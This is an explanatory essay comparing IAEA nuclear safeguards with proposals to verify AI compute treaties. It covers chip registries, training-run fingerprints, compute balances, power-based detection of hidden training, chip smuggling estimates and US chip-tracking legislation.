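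The IAEA could directly test whether its safeguards detect diversion by having an operator, with the government's consent, secretly move a known quantity of material to a guarded store and falsify the records to hide it. Repeating this at several plants would show how often the accounts, seals and cameras each revealed the loss.

Since North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, as an article from Georgia Tech explains. These sources can show that a reactor is running or that a bomb has exploded, but they cannot replace a measured inventory. Satellite images of Iran's tunnels at Isfahan have the same limitation. In both countries, intelligence has not publicly replaced the information that inspections had provided.

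Deterrence is harder to test. If accounting deters diversion, states that want a bomb should avoid declared material and build secret plants instead. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all had undeclared facilities that the IAEA initially missed, which fits this prediction and is hard to explain by low demand for weapons. But some of these states may have had too little suitable material to divert. Government records comparing the two routes would be better evidence, especially if they showed that officials rejected diversion because they expected inspectors to notice the missing material.

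## Proposals to account for AI compute

Researchers have proposed two kinds of account for AI compute. The first lists the chips and their locations. It resembles the account at a power reactor, because chips, like fuel assemblies, have serial numbers and inspectors can count them again if they lose track. The second compares the computation the chips could have performed with the work their owner declares. It is closer to the account at a bulk plant, where staff have to measure a flow. But uranium that has passed through a plant still exists and can be measured later, while a chip's past operations leave only records and results, and its unused capacity cannot be stored.

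Two works from 2023 supplied most of the basic ideas. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a system for checking whether anyone has used large numbers of chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Baker described in an appendix how inspectors could verify a register of AI chips with methods borrowed from nuclear arms control, but offered this as an illustration, not a policy suggestion.

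### Accounting for the chips

In Baker's illustration, states tell an international organisation the number, locations, specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips. They also declare the machines that make the chips. Owners may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit for a limited time. Accounting starts at the chip factory, where inspectors put instruments on the production machines, compare purchases of materials with declared output, and check what leaves the site. This is practical because so few factories make these chips. Shavit put the number capable of doing so in 2023 at fewer than two dozen worldwide.

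At a data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. This can reveal missing chips but not undeclared ones, so inspectors also count the chips in the server rooms and look for others elsewhere in the building. An operator could claim that a missing chip had just been shipped out, so Baker suggests requiring each site to hold chips for a minimum period. Owners could also have to store old chips for some time before destroying them, so that the chips, unlike plutonium, would be obsolete before anyone could divert them.

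*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for treating AI chips like enriched uranium. The argument is strong if the aim is to account for the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips and enriched uranium both have civil and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted or measured, and come through a concentrated supply chain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers chips much easier to monitor than nuclear material. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), he points out that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A state can also mine its own uranium, as Iraq did, whereas making advanced chips takes equipment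 that very few companies sell.

The comparison is weaker at borders, because chips are not radioactive and customs officers cannot detect them with radiation monitors. It is weakest for activity inside a data centre. A stocktake can reveal that a reactor operator has diverted fuel, because some of the fuel is missing, but it cannot reveal a forbidden training run, which leaves every chip in place.

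*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The equivalent of a physical inventory listing would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the near-term feasibility of this report as low, mainly because no international body has the power to demand it. A public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments is rated high because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

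The low rating reflects current politics and could change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors would need only the chip account if a treaty did no more than cap the number of chips each side could own. To enforce a limit on training, they would also need evidence of how the chips had been used.

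### Logging what each chip did

Shavit would get that evidence from the chips. During training, developers spread a model's internal numbers, called weights, across many chips and update them thousands of times. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and stores a short digital fingerprint of them. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector who finds a fingerprint asks for the matching transcript and checks whether the recorded training would have produced those weights.

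Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of the chips it uses. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that can each perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak speed. A forbidden 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,800 of them running at that speed. If each chip stored a fingerprint once every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,800 would have at least one from the run. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 63 random chips a month for a 90% chance of finding a chip with such a fingerprint. The IAEA's formula for cans of plutonium gives the same number, because both are based on the chance of missing every incriminating item.

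The formula covers only the part of a run that exceeds the limit, since fingerprints from before that point are not evidence that the run broke the limit. Shavit therefore promises this chance of detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the number of chips. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Catching runs of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

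Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to modify or even find them. An owner with unlimited access to a chip could disable the logging, so inspectors would have to look for physical signs of tampering. Some owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the fingerprints do not cover. Most importantly, nobody had a proven method for telling a genuine transcript from a forged one.

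### The compute balance

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check a data centre without identifying everything its chips did. The owner only has to show that too little unverified chip time is left for a violation. In its simplest form, the balance is:

unexplained compute = (number of chips × time) − idle time − verified uses

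The imaginary data centre below has 100,000 H100s. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

| Entry for the year | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 876 |
| Idle time | 26 |
| Active time | 850 |
| Verified training | 308 |
| Verified inference | 500 |
| Unexplained | 42 |

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. To convert chip-hours into operations, inspectors need to know the chips' utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually achieve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

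compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

At 40% utilisation, the active time in the table comes to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The unexplained 5% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The nuclear terms correspond to the two AI accounts as follows.

| Nuclear account | Chip account | Account of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | A factory, store or data centre | A group of chips whose power supply and network links inspectors can monitor |
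| Opening inventory | Chips present at the last count | None |
| Increases | Chips delivered | Number of chips × time |
| Decreases | Chips shipped out or destroyed | Idle time and verified uses |
| Closing physical inventory | Chips found on site | None |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | Missing or surplus chips | Unexplained compute |
| Sigma MUF | Zero, apart from clerical mistakes | Uncertainty about idle time, utilisation and the size of declared work |
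| Significant quantity | Enough chips for a forbidden run | The FLOP limit |
| Timeliness goal | Time needed to install the chips and train a model | Time needed to finish the run and copy the model |
| Containment and surveillance | Seals and cameras | Power sensors and restricted network links |
| Independent measurement | Checking the identifiers of random chips | Re-running part of the declared work |

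An account of computation has no opening or closing inventory. This makes it simpler in one way, because an error in one month's closing stock can't distort the next month's balance, as it can at a reprocessing plant. But it also means inspectors can't correct the record later by measuring the stock again. If they return to Iran's damaged sites, they may still find and weigh the uranium. If they lost access to a data centre for a year, they could count the chips afterwards but couldn't measure the computation done in that year.

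Whether the 6 × 10^25 FLOP of unexplained compute in the example matters depends on the limit for training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest limits. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover training runs as large as some already completed. The unexplained compute is 60 times the proposed limit and six times the 10^25 FLOP that Shavit used to estimate the number of inspectors. If all 100,000 chips worked on one forbidden run, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

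The discrepancy might also be an error in the estimates. If the balance has a standard deviation of 5%, then under the 3.3-sigma rule for nuclear accounts, inspectors could reliably detect hidden use only if it reached at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. To detect 10^25 FLOP from an annual balance, they would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.25%, and to detect 10^24 FLOP, to about 0.025%. Inspectors at the large reprocessing plant in the earlier example would need almost the same precision as in the 10^24 FLOP case, about 0.03%, to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

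Closing the balance every day would help detect sudden violations. The data centre performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and 5% of that is well below the stricter limit. But an owner could spread the run out, just as a state could divert plutonium slowly. About 80 H100s, less than 0.1% of the chips in the building, would perform 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation, but they would pass 10^22 in less than three weeks. Customers who rent chips could similarly split a large job between several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the companies would have to share information to detect this.

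### Why operations are hard to count

Inspectors could measure active chip-hours fairly easily with electricity meters and cameras. Working out how many operations the chips performed in that time is much harder. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to deal with this.

The first is to assume that the owner ran the declared work efficiently. Inspectors calculate how many chip-hours each job should have needed and subtract them from the total. A declared training run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, needs about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and about 56 million at 50%. If inspectors assume 40% and the owner secretly achieved 50%, the owner has nearly 14 million chip-hours left, enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 50% instead would make an honest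 owner who managed only 40% look suspicious, because the same 14 million chip-hours would be unexplained.

Baker and colleagues would err on the side of assuming high efficiency, and offer honest owners technical help to reach it. This is reasonable for training, where they say utilisation of around 50% is already common. It is harder to apply to a company that runs chips below full speed to give its users quick answers.

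The second method is to estimate operations from electricity use. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The chips may also perform more operations than the training strictly requires, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which is called recomputation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An owner who did no recomputation could use the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP for something else and claim it was recomputation. Inspectors could refuse to accept any recomputation, but honest owners would then have to train models less efficiently. Inference avoids this problem because it normally involves no recomputation.

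An owner could also hide work by exploiting differences between machines. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers whose power readings each fit two explanations. The first server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The owner does the larger amount on each, 400 operations in total, but declares the smaller amounts, hiding 200. Inspectors could counter this by rejecting combinations of claims that would waste so much capacity.

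The third method is to compare readings such as power use over time with the pattern expected from each declared job. Inspectors could obtain that pattern by running the job on similar hardware. However, an owner might be able to complete a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical this is.

### Re-running declared work

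All three methods depend on the declared work being genuine, which inspectors can test by repeating a small part of it. For a training run, they choose two consecutive saved copies of the model at random, train the earlier one on the declared data, and check that the result approximately matches the later one. For inference, they run a random sample of users' questions through the declared model and compare the answers with the original ones. Laboratory analysis in a nuclear inspection similarly uses a small sample to test a claim about a large amount of material.

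Unlike a plutonium sample, which an inspector takes from the tank, a re-run starts with files that the owner supplies. A successful re-run shows that the declared calculation produces the declared result, but not that the owner's chips performed it during the period in question. The owner could have done the work earlier or declared the same work twice. Either would overstate the verified uses in the balance, much as a nuclear operator could overstate shipments.

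Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could search for duplicate jobs and for code padded with pointless operations, and could require the training data to be in random order. They also suggest comparing the re-run with values recorded during the original run by the chips, or by devices that intercept data passing between them. Those recordings would tie the files to physical events in the data centre, so they may matter more than the re-run. These defences have had only limited experimental testing. Some do not suit training in which the model generates its own data, because nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

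In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated partial re-running as moderately feasible and thought it would take one to five years to develop. The method needs a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the owner's models or falsify the results.

### Sensors and restricted networks

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that sensors could detect hidden training without an exact count of operations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports 23.4 hours of recordings of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. The method learns the pattern of current during declared work and raises an alarm when the current no longer matches it. It detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated forbidden training with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

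That rate would be too high in a large data centre, since separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings, which should be possible because a large run involves many chips at once. More seriously, the method relies on the operator running the declared work during the initial recording. If the operator trains a forbidden model instead, the monitor can later classify that training as normal.

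*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead uses a whole facility's power consumption to detect training. In large training runs, chips usually work in step, so total power rises and falls with each update of the model. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each update was effective. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, it also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

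These sensors serve a similar purpose to cameras at a reprocessing plant. They can reveal a forbidden activity that the error in the annual balance would hide, but they are poor at measuring how much of it took place. Their results come from small-scale tests and simulations, whereas a state trying to cheat could spend years looking for better ways to disguise the activity.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the network. Training a large model across thousands of chips requires fast links between them, but answering text questions does not. An owner could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Inspectors could then rule out that a group was taking part in a much larger training run without knowing exactly what it did. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready within a year.

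In the example, if all inference ran in such groups, a developer could no longer hide a single run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP within the uncertainty about those 500 million chip-hours. The restriction would not be enough to enforce the stricter limit, because 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year on their own. Better methods for training over slow links would also weaken it.

### Limits that move

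The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since the 1970s because the physics of a chain reaction does not change, but the amount of computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^23 in a year and 3 × 10^22 in two. A treaty that kept its limit at 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit much more capable models each year, while lowering the limit to compensate would require inspectors to find ever smaller runs in the same data centres.

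Scher and colleagues accept that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute rises quickly. Their treaty would let members change the compute limits and would also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance with the research restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers, so they could not calculate the error in their findings as they can for a material balance. Shavit instead argues that inspectors can keep looking for large training runs, even as older capabilities come to require much less compute, if the most worrying models are always those at the frontier and frontier runs stay very large. That would give governments time to prepare for new capabilities but would not keep those capabilities scarce.

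A limit on training also doesn't cover how a model is used afterwards. Daley notes that some models become more capable when they use more computation to reason about each question, without further training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also predicts that checking a model's total training FLOP would not be enough. The compute balance could include inference, as in the example, but negotiators would then need to agree on which uses of a finished model to limit.

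### Copies and secrets

Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but Shavit acknowledges that the owner of a trained model could copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer chips. So the quantity of unexplained compute does not limit how many copies a state could use, and confiscating the chips used to train the model would not remove it. Daley concludes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the resulting model, governments get the information too late for it to serve as a warning.

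One answer is to inspect during training. Shavit suggests looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continuously. This would work best for runs that last months. It would also require more inspections, because smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips.

More frequent inspection makes secrets harder to protect. An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without knowing the design of the plant that made it, but re-running a training job requires the model, the data and the code, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the job inside the trusted cluster and releasing only a verdict on whether the owner complied. Until the check begins, inspectors would hold only digital fingerprints of the files, which prevent the owner from changing the files undetected but do not reveal their contents.

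Daley doubts that this would hide everything from a rival state. A series of short reports could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use, satellite images and hiring, the reports might also show how quickly a country could expand its computing. A government that feared this would restrict access, which would leave more uncertainty and lead its rivals to demand more access. Daley suggests that the two sides jointly test how much information each method leaks before negotiating positions harden. Daley also suggests letting the inspected side check what inspectors collect.

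How much uncertainty to accept would remain a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a compute treaty could cite the 60-fold gap in the example as proof that nobody could verify the treaty, while supporters could reply that sensors and chip inspections would expose most attempts to exploit it.

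Some critics think the whole comparison with the IAEA fails because AI is software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that IAEA safeguards depend on physical measurement, and that an AI agency would need a substitute. This objection does not defeat the chip account or the sensors, because chips, electric currents and network links are all physical. It is stronger against the verified uses in the compute balance, which inspectors would have to infer largely from the owner's files.

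### Acting on a discrepancy

Brundage supports an AI agency modelled on the IAEA but uses Iran to show the model's limits. When he wrote in June 2025, bombs were falling on Iran even though hardly anybody disputed the IAEA's main findings there. Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not establish by measuring uranium. Brundage expects similar disputes over AI, such as whether a company has switched off an important safety feature.

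Governments might also have less time to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes in AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, but that the most dangerous activities might take months.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors who get an ambiguous result could ask for an explanation, then examine more chips or staff at the suspect site, and then ask to see more of the owner's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the owner turn off some or all of the chips during the investigation. Training stops when the chips are off, so this could prevent an unfinished model from being completed. IAEA inspectors have no equivalent measure, because diverted plutonium remains usable even if the plant it came from is shut down.

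A pause would be expensive for an honest company whose customers depended on its chips, and a government determined to finish the run could refuse to pause. The refusal would warn other governments, but they would have less than seven hours to act if the whole data centre in the example were working on a run of 10^24 FLOP.

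## What counts of AI chips show so far

An account of AI chips would need an opening inventory, and no international body has taken one. The closest equivalent is a set of public estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch can attribute most of the world's AI chips to an owner but can locate less than half of their computing capacity in specific data centres.

### A first estimate of the stock

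In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, use Epoch's data to ask how many chips an international AI agreement might miss. They divide the world's frontier AI chips as follows.

| Owner | Chips (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Companies that Epoch can name | 15.7 |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 |
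| Total | 20.2 |

The large data centres Epoch identified housed about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, since some belong to smaller companies that are already known. That would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. This figure is a judgement, because the paper doesn't calculate how many chips further research would trace.

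The paper's 20.2 million may be a measure of computing capacity rather than a number of chips, in which case an inspector could not check it by counting. Epoch often measures the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its peak speed. One of Google's recent TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as around 5% of the total. That implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, close to the paper's figure.

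Epoch had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it failed to subtract them from its "Other" category. The error was as large as the paper's whole estimate of unaccounted-for chips.

Both parts of the estimate are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the world's stock has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025, when the ownership data stop. Epoch has also located many more sites. The 15% figure probably dates from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites. Its *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% of global capacity, across 86 sites, by September 2026, and on 3 December Epoch put it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch.

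Epoch has no chip count for most sites, so it estimates the number from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It estimates how many watts of computing hardware that equipment could cool, then divides by the power that each chip and its supporting hardware would draw. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By comparison, the scale at a uranium fuel plant should be accurate to about 0.05%.

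### Missing declarations

The million unaccounted-for chips are the part of estimated sales for which researchers have not found a buyer. At a nuclear plant, measurement error usually explains most of the material unaccounted for (MUF), but nobody has taken a physical inventory of the chips to compare with the sales figures. If a university bought 500 chips without announcing it, they could be among the million even if all 500 were in its server room. A rule requiring owners to declare their chips would close much of this gap, but better instruments would not.

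The world total is also uncertain. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from revenue and prices because the company doesn't consistently publish sales of each chip. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, which would be 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. A 5% error in the world total would be as large as the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for.

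Comparing chip sales with the chips counted in data centres is a weaker check than it appears, because the two figures are not always independent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* bases its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips mainly on two data centres, which had an estimated 1.3 million of them in January 2026, perhaps half of all those deployed. If Epoch overestimated the chips at those sites, it would overestimate sales too, and the two figures would still agree. At Tokai and THORP, by contrast, the figures being compared came from separate sources.

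The million is also not an upper limit on how many chips someone could hide, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, not which country they are in or who uses them. If a company openly bought 100,000 chips and kept 20,000 of them in a secret building, all 100,000 would still count as traced.

### Factories and buildings

New chips are easier to account for because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors use. Governments could halt production if necessary.

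These bottlenecks also make it possible to check sales figures. Epoch AI estimates how much wafer supply, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing these figures with industry estimates of supply. If a designer reported selling a million chips but had bought memory for 1.2 million, it would have to explain the difference. IAEA inspectors similarly compare a reactor's declared plutonium with the energy the reactor produced.

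Inspectors would have to check the waste, as they do at an enrichment plant, because a factory could exaggerate how many chips fail testing. If it packaged a million chips and reported that 10% had failed when only 5% had, it could secretly sell 50,000 working chips. Requiring the factory to keep its rejects until inspectors had counted them would make this much harder. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, although their output is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing capacity.

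After a chip leaves the factory, it may pass from a server assembler to a reseller and then to a cloud company. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, proposed that the US government require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported or re-exported, or changes owner abroad. It argued that this would make controlled chips much easier to track outside the United States. States already have to report comparable transfers of nuclear material to the IAEA within about a month or two. Epoch's estimates also record only increases, with no explicit deduction for chips that owners have retired.

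### How large a hidden site could be

Inspectors who could not trace old chips through records would have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, most of which concentrate on monitoring known sites, but they think the search for hidden sites would fail before the monitoring did. They conclude that undisguised data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

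| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Other buildings that look similar |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't help much in finding a site that small, because the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Even a steady load of 10 MW could be a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. An owner who generated electricity on site would leave no record with a utility.

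The 10 MW figure is based on one study, in which software classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies, or researchers who tried harder, might find smaller sites. Sites above 10 MW could also be missed. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

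All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Epoch finds many sites through company announcements, news reports and building permits, which a secret project would avoid. Spreading training over many sites would also weaken any search that relies on building size.

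Sites near the limit of detection are large enough to matter under the strictest proposed treaty. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three days, and 1,000 could do it in a month. Research can need far less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and cites a finding that developers needed less than that for around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

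### Smuggling as a test of sales records

American export controls show how reliable sales records are when some buyers want to mislead the seller. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

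| Estimate | Period | Median or central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch, from chips leaving legal channels | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch, from sales inside China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
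| Epoch, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch based part of its own model on the CNAS method. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips. To estimate a total from these cases, Epoch has to assume what share of smuggling is discovered. It uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That assumption is much less reliable than sigma MUF, which analysts can derive from repeated measurements of the same material.

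Most of the allegations remain unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro in connection with $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, but Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion in hardware did.

Another case looks much more like a nuclear stocktake. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a gap of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports. Measurement error cannot explain a gap that large in countable items, but an incomplete catalogue or chips in storage might. Epoch's model allows for the possibility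 that none of the uncatalogued chips went to China. Megaspeed is a known owner, so these chips could all have counted as traced.

Customs records can be compared across countries, much as the IAEA matches one area's shipments with another's receipts. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch says the pattern is consistent with smuggling. But two customs services can record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, so the mismatch justifies investigation but doesn't show how many chips went missing. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate how many chips were diverted.

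Smuggled chips may make up much of the gap in the ownership figures. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to China. That figure probably excludes smuggled chips, because it is close to the total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling report implies China had bought legally or made. Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership estimates only on 30 April 2026. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the earlier version, the smuggled chips would have been included under "other" owners.

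Sales records therefore seem adequate for the large cloud companies, which publish their spending and build data centres that are visible in satellite images. They are much less reliable for the buyers an inspector would most want to find, those with something to hide.

### Checking where chips are

After a chip is sold, a government could ask for proof of its location. In one method, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A slow or missing reply would prove little, because the network might be congested or the chip switched off. Someone would then have to check in person, as inspectors do when they find a broken seal.

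The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported chips had reached a forbidden destination. By mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Later that month, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that support for tighter export law was growing in both parties. Observers expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

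The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

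Much would depend on which checks the government chose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are one of several mechanisms that would satisfy it. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Iraq's plan to take its reactor fuel just after a routine inspection suggests that the objection is sound.

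The committee's text covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The act could make smuggling harder, but it would not produce an inventory of the world's chips.

### What a registry could fix

A registry could quickly cover most of the world's AI computing capacity by starting with declarations from five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the capacity sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, about half of all capacity ever sold is less than nine months old. A registry that recorded only new chips would therefore cover about half the total after nine months and about 84% after two years.

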